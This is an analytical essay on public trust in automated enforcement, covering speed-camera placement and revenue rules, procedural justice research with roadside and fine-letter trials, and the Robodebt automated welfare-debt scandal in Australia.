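A hidden camera is easy to see as a trap. A critic may ask why the authorities would hide it if they wanted drivers to slow down. In *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy*, Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) surveyed 1,168 Australian drivers using five components of legitimacy proposed by the criminologist Justice Tankebe: lawfulness (whether the law matches people's moral values), the obligation to obey, procedural fairness, distributive fairness (whether people get the outcomes they deserve) and effectiveness. The researchers asked about visible and hidden cameras separately only for distributive fairness and effectiveness.

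On a four-point scale, drivers rated visible cameras 2.78 on average for fair outcomes and hidden cameras 2.50. Their ratings for effectiveness differed much more, at 4.50 for visible cameras and 2.86 for hidden ones on a seven-point scale. By convention, the difference in fairness is small to medium (Cohen's d = 0.34) and the difference in effectiveness is medium to large (d = 0.75). About 35 per cent of drivers gave hidden cameras the lowest score for effectiveness, compared with 10 per cent for visible cameras.

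No question covered why the authorities use cameras, so the survey is only indirect evidence about trust in their purpose. Drivers may have rated hidden cameras lower because they suspected a trap, or because they thought a camera nobody sees cannot make anyone brake.

The drivers were probably wrong about effectiveness. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios review a trial in which the authorities replaced visible cameras with hidden ones, while advertising and signs warned that there might be hidden cameras in the area. Speeding, crashes and deaths fell and stayed lower for the following two years. In another study, the effect of visible mobile cameras disappeared within 1,500 metres. Drivers who do not know where the cameras are have a reason to slow down everywhere. A road authority may therefore have to choose between the cameras that drivers prefer and the ones that do more for safety, although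 area-wide warning signs may reduce the conflict. Most of the trials predate phone apps that reveal camera locations, and 61 per cent of the drivers in the survey had used such apps.

Drivers reported less speeding if they felt that speeding law matched their moral values or that they ought to obey it. Once the researchers had accounted for these beliefs, drivers' views on the fairness and effectiveness of either kind of camera did not predict how much they said they sped. Making cameras visible may therefore reduce resentment without improving compliance. The data come from a single survey of self-reported behaviour, so they cannot establish cause and effect.

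### Rules about siting, fines and money

In October 2023, California authorised a pilot programme for speed cameras, according to LegiScan's *Vehicles* (2023). To answer the charge that cameras are a "money grab", the law limits where they can go, whom they penalise and how cities can spend the money. Supporters of cameras recommend many of the same rules elsewhere, but few of the rules have evidence behind them.

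The best evidence on whether people trust the purpose of cameras concerns where they are placed. *Survey-Based Evaluation of Public Perceptions of Automated Speed Enforcement* cites a Maryland telephone survey in which 86 per cent supported cameras in school zones and 62 per cent supported them on residential streets. Streetsblog USA reports that participants in Ralph's survey complained about cameras at the bottom of steep hills, at the very edge of school zones and in places where the speed limit had just changed. Drivers can easily exceed the limit by accident in such places, so a camera there looks like a way to catch people. Ralph recommends choosing sites solely on crash statistics. The streets where California's pilot allows cameras include those that meet the state's standard for a "safety corridor", according to an analysis by the California State Senate. People clearly care where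 cameras are, but publishing crash figures for each site might not persuade them that it was chosen for safety.

The evidence on operating hours and signs is mainly what people say they want. *Survey-Based Evaluation* covered 502 drivers in the US state of Georgia, where 286 school zones had cameras by January 2024. About three quarters wanted the authorities to publish speed limits and enforcement hours clearly. A 2025 bill there would have confined the cameras to class hours on school days and required clearer signs, while two rival bills would have abolished the cameras. Limiting the hours would answer drivers like Carlos Acosta, who got his Florida tickets while the children were indoors. No one has tested whether it would change many people's view of the motive. The Georgia researchers recruited partly through social media and a school travel programme, and acknowledge that opponents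 may be underrepresented.

A speed tolerance, a margin over the limit within which drivers get no ticket, addresses the complaint that cameras punish trivial mistakes. In California, drivers going 11 to 15 miles per hour over the limit get a warning the first time and a $50 fine the second time, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *California AB-645 Vehicles*. People on low incomes pay half or less. But a generous tolerance also reduces safety. Most of the extra speeding in Toronto after the cameras were removed was by no more than 10 kilometres per hour, which would not lead to a ticket from a camera in California. No experiment seems to have tested whether a tolerance makes people trust the purpose of the cameras more.

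Ring-fencing means reserving the income from fines for a particular use. California's cities must first use it to cover the programme's costs. They must then spend any surplus on traffic calming (physical measures such as speed bumps) within three years or lose it to a state fund for walking and cycling, according to FindLaw. This stops a city from using fines to cover a shortfall in its general budget. But the campaign group Bike East Bay's *California Speed Camera Bill AB 645* points out that the law provides no separate funding and assumes that tickets will pay the running costs. A city therefore still needs drivers to speed unless it pays for its cameras from other funds.

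In the British survey, Hill and colleagues found that 70 per cent supported automated enforcement if it reduced accidents and casualties, compared with 47 per cent if it generated revenue to invest in road safety. So even a promise to spend the money on safety may backfire, perhaps because it confirms that the scheme makes money. The result is not conclusive, because the question gave paths for cyclists and pedestrians as examples of the spending, and some drivers may have objected to those. It might be safer to present enforcement as a way to reduce casualties and to publish the accounts. Among the British respondents, 63 per cent wanted local figures on penalties published regularly, and about three quarters of the Georgia drivers wanted to know how much money cameras raised and where it went.

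California also requires a camera to show results. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a camera must stop operating on a street unless it meets at least one of three targets within 18 months: a 20 per cent fall in vehicles going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit, a 20 per cent fall in repeat offenders, or any reduction in the 85th percentile speed (the speed that 85 per cent of vehicles do not exceed). A city can also keep the camera by adding traffic calming. In principle the rule is a good answer to suspicion about revenue, since a camera that earns money without slowing anyone down must stop operating. But a camera could pass with a tiny improvement, because one target is enough and the third sets no minimum reduction. There is no evidence yet on whether the rule affects public trust.

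Paying contractors for each ticket gives them a direct interest in more offences, which a flat fee would remove. Some American cities give private firms a large percentage of the fines, and sometimes a bonus for each violation, according to Streetsblog USA. Ralph and her colleagues regard such contracts as among the worst uses of camera revenue. Respondents quoted in *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) want schemes to be revenue neutral, with the industry "kept on a short leash". Nobody appears to have measured how changing the contract affects the number of tickets or public trust.

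The nearest parallel is police ticket quotas, which several American states have banned. According to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, research on bans in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee found little evidence that they reduced the number of tickets, and even found a slight increase in traffic tickets. But a police chief can keep up informal pressure after a ban, whereas a contractor on a flat fee earns nothing extra from another ticket, although the city would still receive the fine.

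## Procedural justice when no official is present

Drivers who believe a camera is there for safety may still dislike the way it fines them. No officer stops them or asks why they were speeding, and they learn about the offence from a letter. Psychologists study such objections as matters of procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority makes a decision and treats the person concerned, rather than the fairness of the result.

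Researchers usually break procedural justice into four elements. Voice is the chance to give one's side before the decision and have it considered. Neutrality means applying a rule to everyone consistently and without bias. Respect means treating people politely and with dignity, and trustworthy motives means sincerely caring about the people the authority deals with. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler treats voice and neutrality as parts of fair decision-making, and respect and trust as parts of fair personal treatment.

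A speed camera applies the same threshold to every car, so it does well on neutrality. Drivers have no voice before the fine goes out, because no one is there to hear them. Respect and motives are harder to assess because a machine has neither, so drivers can only judge the people who run it and send the letters.

### Control over the result, or a sign of one's standing

The theory began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, whose 1975 book *Procedural Justice* compared two kinds of trial. In an adversary trial each side presents its own case, while in an inquisitorial trial the judge leads the investigation. According to a review by Diamond and Zeisel, the book describes laboratory experiments on how well the two procedures perform and how well the people involved think they perform.

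Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control from decision control. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) defines process control as how far people can present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is the power to shape the decision itself. In his review *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) explains that people keep both kinds of control when they bargain with each other, give up decision control in an adversary trial, and give up both in an autocratic procedure. A camera fine is autocratic in this sense, at least until the driver appeals.

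Most of the American students in the experiments thought the adversary procedure was the fairest. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people who must leave a decision to someone else want to influence the evidence to improve their chances of a good result.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in the late 1980s. They argued that people depend on the groups they belong to and look to an authority's behaviour for signs of whether the group values them. In *Procedural Context and Culture*, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) list three such signs: recognition of the person's status, reason to trust that the authority means well, and neutral decisions. On this view, people want a hearing even if it cannot change the result.

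Some evidence supports Lind and Tyler. In *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness*, an experiment with 119 students, participants thought a procedure was fairer when it gave them more process control, whether or not the decision was binding. If people wanted process control only to influence the result, it should have mattered less when the decision was not binding, because they could reject it.

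MacCoun describes how New Jersey tried to relieve its courts in the 1980s by sending smaller car-accident claims to a quick, non-binding arbitration hearing. Few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway, but the share that ended in a private settlement fell from 92 to 45 per cent because so many people chose to have the hearing. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. People may prefer to give a researcher the nobler reason, but their decision to attend also suggests that they valued the hearing.

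Control may still matter for behaviour. Makkai and Braithwaite's *Procedural Justice* (1996) studied how regulated organisations responded to enforcement. Of the facets of procedural justice it measured, only the chief executive's sense of having some control over the process was significantly associated with changes in compliance.

### What the two explanations predict for a camera

Speeding is an offence whether or not the driver meant to do it, so an excuse helps only if an officer is willing to let the driver off. If people want voice, the chance to give their side, because it might change the result, a camera should annoy mainly drivers whose excuse might have worked, and a good appeal system should make up for most of the loss. If they want voice as a sign of their standing, a camera should also annoy drivers who have no excuse. The table extends this reasoning to the other elements.

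| Element | If people want control over the result | If people want signs of their standing |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Drivers with a good excuse miss it | Drivers miss it even with no excuse |
| Neutrality | Drivers who expect officers to be biased welcome it | Drivers welcome equal treatment but may feel like a number |
| Respect | A courteous notice makes little difference | A courteous notice helps |
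| Trustworthy motives | They matter as a clue to future decisions | They matter as a sign of concern |

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about a courteous letter that gives drivers no new way to change the fine. Such a letter should make no difference to people who care only about the result, but it should increase acceptance among people who want to feel respected.

Neither explanation firmly predicts how much drivers will mind a camera overall. MacCoun reports that across 45 studies, fair procedure typically mattered more to people when the result was bad for them, as a fine is. But in laboratory experiments, having no say mattered less to people who knew what others had received. A driver who knows that everyone caught at the same speed pays the same fine may therefore be less bothered by having no say.

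Neutrality may also matter less than the other elements. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy* reports that the public's view of the courts depended more on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about people than on whether they let people have their say and decided impartially. If the same is true of traffic enforcement, neutrality, the element cameras supply best, does little for their legitimacy.

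### Drivers who found cameras too neutral

Wells (2008), in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, studied how British drivers viewed speed cameras. She analysed online forums, held focus groups with 29 drivers and observed 20 sessions of a speed awareness course. Many of the drivers thought cameras were too impartial, neutral and consistent. They wanted to talk to an officer who would consider the circumstances, and they assumed officers would charge only drivers who posed a serious danger.

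These drivers thought fair treatment meant individual treatment, which in practice means fining some people and letting others off for the same speed. More neutrality would not have satisfied them. But Wells's findings do not show why the drivers wanted an officer. They may have wanted someone to take them seriously, or expected an officer to let them go.

Other British offenders made the same complaint. Corbett and Grayson (2010), in *Speed limit enforcement as perceived by offenders*, analysed comments that drivers with penalty points had added, unprompted, to a postal survey. One wrote, "Cameras may not lie but they do not tell the whole story." Of 927 comments, 15 per cent criticised the points system as unfair and only 7 per cent were positive. In the survey itself, however, 53 per cent of drivers with points supported using cameras to reduce casualties. People with a grievance are more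 likely to fill in a comments box, so the comments are good evidence of what offenders complain about but not of how many are unhappy.

In focus groups that Truelove and colleagues describe, young Australian drivers thought police officers respected them and gave them a voice, but did not treat them neutrally. They believed officers judged them for having provisional licence plates, driving certain types of car or being male. People who expect this bias from officers have more reason to like automated enforcement.

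A 2016 survey of 237 young novice drivers in Queensland fits this pattern. The researchers asked about all four elements for mobile speed cameras and for point-to-point cameras, which measure a car's average speed between two places. For both kinds of camera, neutrality was the only element associated with less self-reported speeding. The survey cannot establish that drivers slow down because they see cameras as neutral. Drivers who rarely speed also rarely get fined, which may make it easier for them to see cameras as fair.

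### Officers and AI phone cameras compared

Truelove and colleagues compared officers more directly with the AI cameras that detect drivers using phones. They interviewed 26 Queensland police officers by telephone and surveyed 292 drivers in 2021 and 2022.

The officers said they gave drivers a chance to explain, such as by asking whether there was an emergency. When one driver claimed a death in the family, the officer asked for the dead woman's name and the hospital, and the driver told him to just write the ticket. Officers pointed out that nobody can ask a driver such questions before a camera fine goes out. However, many said they would never let a driver off with a warning, because police policy classes phone use as a life-or-death offence. A few made exceptions, such as for someone checking a map in a traffic jam. Most drivers at these roadside stops therefore get a hearing that will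 not change the result. The officers also had reason to present their own conduct in a good light.

The drivers in the survey imagined getting a fine for using a phone while driving, once from an officer and once from a camera. For each, they rated how likely various kinds of fair treatment were on a five-point scale. The table gives the difference between the officer and camera ratings as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The two values marked "about 0" are calculated from the study's test statistics.

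| Rating | Advantage of the officer (d) |
|---|---|
| Respect | 0.34 |
| Politeness | 0.32 |
| Listening | 0.30 |
| Confidence in a correct decision | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.22 |
| Trustworthy motives | About 0 |
| Voice | About 0 |

These differences are small. Drivers rated the officer 4.12 for fairness on average and the camera 3.87, so they expected reasonably fair treatment from both. The officer scored furthest above the camera on respect and politeness, which fits the idea that people look for signs of their standing.

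Oddly, drivers expected an officer to listen more but did not expect more opportunity to express their views. Truelove and colleagues suggest that few people have been stopped for phone use, so many may not know that an officer would let them explain. Or drivers may have counted the right to contest a camera fine as an opportunity to speak, but doubted that anyone would pay attention. Voice requires both an opportunity to speak and someone who pays attention, and an objection form guarantees only the opportunity.

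The survey has three weaknesses as evidence about real fines. At most nine of the 292 drivers had ever received a phone fine, so nearly all were guessing. They rated "camera-based adjudication", although in Queensland an officer makes the final decision, and some might have given higher ratings if they had known this. None of the seven reported ratings was specifically about neutrality, the element on which a camera should do best. The officer's overall advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

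### Trials at the roadside

Surveys and interviews compare existing enforcement. To find out whether better treatment changes people's views, researchers have to change the treatment. Queensland police did this in a trial of 60 random breath-testing operations, in which officers pull over hundreds of drivers and test them for alcohol. A normal stop lasted about 30 seconds and involved very little conversation.

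The researchers randomly chose which operations would use a script covering all four elements. Officers explained that they had picked drivers at random (neutrality), talked about deaths from drink-driving (trustworthy motives), invited questions (voice) and thanked drivers for their cooperation (respect). *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports that drivers who heard the script were more satisfied, saw the police as fairer, trusted them more and said they were more willing to follow police instructions.

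Only 13 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire, and the rate was lower among those who had heard the script. Drivers who resented the longer stop may have thrown the form away, although a later analysis found that the results would hold under a moderate bias of this kind. A more important limit for automated enforcement is that drivers who passed the breath test were judging only a polite delay, while drivers who receive a camera notice have to pay a fine.

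A trial in Adana, Turkey, came closer to that situation, since police had stopped all 458 drivers for speeding. Drivers whom officers treated according to procedural justice principles thought better of the encounter, but not of traffic police in general.

MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the Queensland result in Scotland during a road safety campaign over Christmas 2013. They arranged 20 road policing units in matched pairs and randomly assigned one unit in each pair to the new approach. Scottish police are not allowed to test drivers for alcohol at random, and officers disliked the idea of a script, so the researchers gave them a list of key messages and a leaflet to hand out.

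Drivers' sense of fair treatment and satisfaction with the stop improved in the control areas but not in the areas with the new approach. The approach had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy. MacQueen and Bradford conclude that the messages and leaflet did some harm, but the evidence is weak. The two negative effects were significant only at the 10 per cent level, just 6.6 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire, and 39 per cent of the replies came from two of the control units.

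The failure to help is easier to explain. Scottish officers already chatted with drivers and explained the stop, and at least 80 per cent of drivers gave positive answers to each question about the encounter. The Queensland script replaced near silence, so it had much more room to improve the encounter. MacQueen and Bradford also suspect that officers trying to remember the messages sounded scripted or held drivers up for too long. In a later paper, they attribute the failure to misunderstandings that kept the police from carrying out the trial as planned.

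The standard camera notice contains almost nothing designed to make people feel fairly treated, so camera enforcement is more like Queensland's 30-second stop than a Scottish conversation. If the Queensland and Scottish results differ because one kind of stop had more room for improvement, a small courtesy could have more effect on a camera fine than on a police stop.

### Whether fair treatment changes behaviour

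The roadside trials measured opinions and intentions. The larger claim of procedural justice theory is that fair treatment makes people see an authority as legitimate and therefore obey the law. Researchers have debated this causal chain for decades.

Tyler supported the claim in 1990 by interviewing the same people in Chicago twice. Their initial opinion of how fair the police and courts were predicted their later compliance better than their initial compliance predicted their later opinion. Gibson had argued in 1989 for the opposite causation, in which people assume an institution's procedures are fair because they already see it as legitimate.

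In the national US survey that Gibson used, the correlation was 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and accepting decisions. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Tyler and a colleague replied that their theory implied this result, because if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the expected correlation is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06. But Gibson's account, in which legitimacy comes first and influences both of the other opinions, implies the same correlation. MacCoun concludes that the causation almost certainly runs in both directions.

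Trust and fair treatment are linked less strongly to behaviour than to opinions. MacCoun cites a California survey that used standardised coefficients, which run roughly from 0 for no association to 1 for a very strong one. The coefficients for trust and fair treatment were 0.46 and 0.32 for accepting an authority's decision, but 0.12 and 0.06 for complying with it. The researchers suggested that people may also comply because they fear punishment, which is clearly true of drivers who slow down at a camera.

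In a 2019 meta-analysis, Walters and Bolger found support for the idea that fair treatment makes people see authorities as legitimate, which in turn makes them more likely to comply. But the direct association between fair treatment and compliance was fairly weak, and it disappeared when they looked only at studies that followed people over time. A survey of South Korean drivers found no link between police legitimacy and the intention to speed, and a survey of drivers in Ghana found no link between police fairness and self-reported traffic violations.

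Nagin and Telep made the best-known criticism in papers from 2017 and 2020. They argue that the research mostly relates one perception to another, so it has not established that people would obey the law more if the police treated them better. For example, someone brought up to respect authority may both think well of the police and keep to the speed limit, without either causing the other.

Defenders of the theory reply that people respond to their impression of a procedure, and that this impression predicts trust, legitimacy and cooperation better than an authority's effectiveness does. They can also cite experiments in which the treatment people read about changed their stated intention to pay tax. This is a reasonable defence of the psychology, but it only partly answers Nagin and Telep. A police force can change how its officers behave, but the Scottish trial showed that this does not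 always improve people's impressions. The best test would randomly vary the treatment and check official records of what people did.

### A letter with the fine

Queensland ran such a test on drivers caught by speed cameras in August and September 2017. The researchers randomly assigned batches of fines to go out with or without an extra letter from the police, then counted each driver's offences over the following year. The final sample was 16,155 drivers, of whom 8,209 got the letter.

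The letter gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes and explained how the authorities set speed limits. It also described what the fines paid for, such as road improvements and blood products for hospitals. The researchers intended this information to convey respect, neutrality and trustworthy motives. They could not offer drivers a conversation, so voice played little part.

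Truelove and colleagues also report that drivers aged 25 and over who received the letter were 11 per cent less likely to be fined again for speeding. The analysis counted fines, so the figure is closer to a reduction in fines than in people fined. The letter had no significant effect on drivers under 25 or on other traffic offences.

An 11 per cent reduction is impressive for a letter, but the statistics leave some doubt. Only one of the four tests gave a significant result. If the letter had no effect, the chance of at least one such result in four independent tests would be about 19 per cent. The analysis also adjusted for how long each driver went before offending again. The letter could have changed that interval, so adjusting for it can distort the estimate. The results also do not prove that the letter works better on older drivers, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant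 one in another may differ only by chance.

Even if the 11 per cent is right, the trial cannot show that fair treatment was the cause. The letter combined courtesy with facts about crashes, and no group received the facts alone. Nobody asked the drivers whether they felt more fairly treated. The researchers acknowledge that the letter may have worked by teaching people about speeding, but they doubt that drivers slowed down because they felt watched, since other offences did not fall. However, a second item about speeding in the same envelope might have reminded drivers of speed cameras in particular, which would also reduce speeding without reducing other offences.

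If fair treatment did help, the result would favour Lind and Tyler's explanation, since the letter gave drivers no extra control over the fine. It would also be a useful counterexample to the British survey by Hill and colleagues, in which support was lower for enforcement that raised money for road safety. The letter told drivers how the state spent the fines, and this did not appear to make their behaviour worse.

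The trial is only indirect evidence about machines in authority. The camera detected the offence, but the courtesy came from the police, an institution that drivers already knew. Both groups had been caught by a camera, so the trial did not compare machines with officers. It suggests that an authority can partly make up for the lack of conversation in automated enforcement by writing to people courteously.

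### Letters that suggest a human has looked

British police send large numbers of warning letters, which carry no fine. In *Enveloping the research evidence*, Savigar-Shaw and Wells review how to write these letters and suggest a way to include each of the four elements of procedural justice. Police can show trustworthy motives by explaining why they were checking and how they handled the case. They can show respect by using polite language that does not accuse the driver. They can show neutrality by describing the evidence and stating that others caught in the same way get the same outcome. They can give the driver a voice by including contact details.

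These suggestions are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Operation Tutelage, a British scheme, sent more than 700,000 letters between 2020 and 2023 to the registered keepers of vehicles that seemed to be uninsured. The letters drew partly on procedural justice research, and almost 80 per cent of the keepers reportedly then insured their vehicles. Without a similar group who received no letter or a blunter one, we cannot know how much of this was due to the wording. Some people had probably just forgotten to renew, and any reminder would have worked for them.

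Contact details give people a voice only if someone reads the replies and can change the decision. Otherwise, people can speak but don't expect anyone to listen, as in the Australian survey.

Savigar-Shaw and Wells also recommend a senior officer's signature, to remind drivers that their offence has "come to the attention of another human". The signature is meant to supply the human attention that a machine lacks, but it could easily become a pretence. MacCoun warns that authorities can use the appearance of fair procedure as an easy way to make people accept a bad result. He describes a case in which the court had a settlement ready, but the plaintiff might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story. She then agreed to the settlement.

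Putting an officer's signature on a Dutch speeding fine would mislead the driver, even if it made the fine feel fairer, because computers issue these fines without anyone reviewing them. A signature would be accurate on a Queensland phone fine, because an officer looks at each case.

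## Error and the burden of proof: Robodebt

The drivers in Queensland's letter trial had almost certainly been speeding, so the letter could only change how they felt about a fine they owed. Many people who received a Robodebt notice owed nothing, so their reactions are evidence about how people respond when an automated demand is wrong and they have to prove it, which the camera studies barely address.

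The burden of proof is the duty to show that a breach or a debt exists. An agency seeking repayment normally carries that burden. Under Robodebt, Centrelink asserted a debt and the person had to show that there was none.

### How a mismatch became a debt

Australia's unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks and got more help in fortnights when they found little work. The tax office's records were less detailed, because employers reported how much they had paid each worker in the financial year and over what period, and they could give the whole year as the period.

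The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described how Centrelink used the tax record to check the fortnightly one, in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment in the recipients' class action, gives much the same account:

1. Centrelink's computers compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had declared.
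2. If the two differed, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update their income online by a certain date.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the employment period. This is income averaging.
4. The system worked out what benefit the person should have received on those averaged earnings. If Centrelink had paid more, the system recorded the difference as a debt, in some cases with a 10 per cent fee on top.
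5. Centrelink took the money out of current benefits or asked former recipients for a repayment plan. If they did not respond, it could use debt collectors or seize their tax refunds.

The third step caught people who were trying to cooperate. A casual security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, confirmed the employer's figure because it was the right total for the year. Centrelink then sent him a debt notice for A$3,777.43, but cut the debt to zero after he supplied more detail. He had no warning that confirming the figure would lead the system to average it.

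The letters used phrases like "You need to tell us", although Centrelink had not issued the letters under any of its legal powers to demand information. Staff also left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

Felicity Button, who had received student payments while training as a nurse, was one of those who got a letter in September 2016. She told SBS News' *$548.5 million* that she queried the debt for nearly a year and was then put on a plan to repay A$20 a week. In September 2017 her card failed when she tried to pay for her baby's medical appointment, because a debt collector had taken A$11,571 from her account.

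### A simplified example

Suppose someone works for the first half of a financial year, earns A$26,000 and then loses the job. They spend the other 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly report no income. The employer gives the tax office the right total but enters the whole year as the period of employment.

Suppose also that a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The real income tests were more complicated, but the method was the same.

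| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average earnings: A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights | A$1,000 |
| Earnings above the free allowance: A$1,000 − A$100 | A$900 |
| Benefit reduction per fortnight: 50% of A$900 | A$450 |
| False debt: A$450 × 13 fortnights on benefit | A$5,850 |

A 10 per cent fee would bring the demand to A$6,435. The true debt is zero. (The example assumes a benefit of at least A$450 a fortnight, since Centrelink could not reclaim more than it had paid.)

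The arithmetic and the A$26,000 are correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the person earned at a constant rate all year. If the employer had entered the right dates, averaging would have put A$2,000 into each of the 13 working fortnights and nothing into the fortnights on benefit, so there would have been no debt. But accurate dates would not have helped a casual worker whose shifts varied from week to week.

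Averaging could also understate a debt. Someone who had hidden A$26,000 earned entirely while on benefit would have owed more than the A$5,850, because averaging would have moved half of those earnings into fortnights when they received no benefit. Glenn found that averaging had helped some people and overstated the debts of others, but the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had never modelled how often each happened.

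The example closely resembles a real complaint. Ms H left her job in November 2010, moved house and claimed unemployment benefit, but her former employer's record covered the full financial year. She received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. She sent bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. Staff told her that there was nothing she could do without payslips and a separation certificate. Her debt also eventually fell to zero.

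### Who had to find the evidence

Before Robodebt, the compliance officers who handled discrepancies could legally require employers to supply pay details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real earnings. Under Robodebt the department stopped using this power, and recipients, who didn't have it, had to find the records themselves.

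People often could not prove their past earnings. Centrelink had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, yet under the scheme it asked about earnings from five or more years earlier. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits.

The change also made the scheme financially worthwhile. Glenn reports that the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the annual number under the old process. Writing to employers in all these cases would have required a vast number of extra staff. Shifting the work to recipients and treating their silence as agreement cost the department almost nothing.

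Most people did not respond, and in pilots in 2015 only about 40 per cent made contact. Some of the rest had moved, did not understand the letter, or no longer checked an online account they had last used years before. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the department's figures showed that 99,404 people had averaged debts by late January 2017, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

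It is hard to say how many of these debts were wrong. News reports at the time often gave an error rate of 20 per cent. Glenn writes that this was the share of people who got a first letter, explained the discrepancy and turned out to have no debt. The share had been similar under the old manual reviews, at 17 per cent in 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009–10. He was right that it is not an error rate for debts, but it does not show that the debts were accurate either. It leaves out people who owed something but less than Centrelink demanded, and people who never replied and so had no chance to correct the amount.

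In five of Glenn's case studies, reassessment cut the total debt from A$16,211 to A$1,210, a fall of 93 per cent. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the typical error was probably smaller.

Robodebt also had faults unrelated to averaging. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it counted some wages twice because it treated two versions of an employer's name as different businesses. Better software could have fixed these faults but not the averaging, because an annual total does not contain the fortnightly figures that the law required.

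### Sums, courts and settlements

Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. On average, that is roughly A$4,100 asserted per person and A$2,000 recovered from each person who paid. Other counts of the people affected are higher. The class action covered about 648,000 people, but this included many whose debts Centrelink had calculated from their own payslips or bank statements. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese and other ministers, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

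| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Staff start applying the new method by hand |
| September 2016 | The automated system goes into full operation |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman recommends improvements but does not question the scheme's legality |
| 19 November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaging alone, and recipients start a class action |
| 27 November 2019 | In a test case, *Amato*, the government agrees to a Federal Court declaration that an averaged debt was invalid |
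| May 2020 | The government promises to refund averaged debts |
| November 2020 | The government settles the class action for A$112 million |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay up to A$548.5 million more |
| March 2026 | The anti-corruption commission reports on six people |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves the 2025 settlement |

The A$112 million came on top of the refunds and mostly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. When Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

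The Royal Commission then called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that dishonesty and collusion had kept its lack of a legal basis hidden. It also published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. Two class members used these documents to challenge the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second one.

Beach (2026) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who had money taken for a debt based on averaged income can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The court expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

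The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister.

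### Why it lasted four years

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and claimed that the method for assessing income would not change. The wider package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

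The scheme came close to collapse in early 2017, when newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts. The Ombudsman, Glenn, was investigating and asked about the legal advice. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers called averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true in the sense that the computers had done the sums correctly, but it left open whether that information could prove a debt at all. Ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

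Successful individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department corrected those people's debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed, but that might have produced a ruling that applied to everybody. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the next person to appeal could not learn about the earlier wins. In 2019 the department tried the same approach in the Federal Court, recalculating one woman's debt as zero in the hope of ending her case.

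The right of appeal may have helped to preserve a bad system in Robodebt, although such a right usually makes automated decisions safer. Appeals removed from the scheme the people most able to challenge its method, while the rest kept paying.

Politics also helped. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and ministers presented the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Alan Tudge, minister for human services during the outcry, used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

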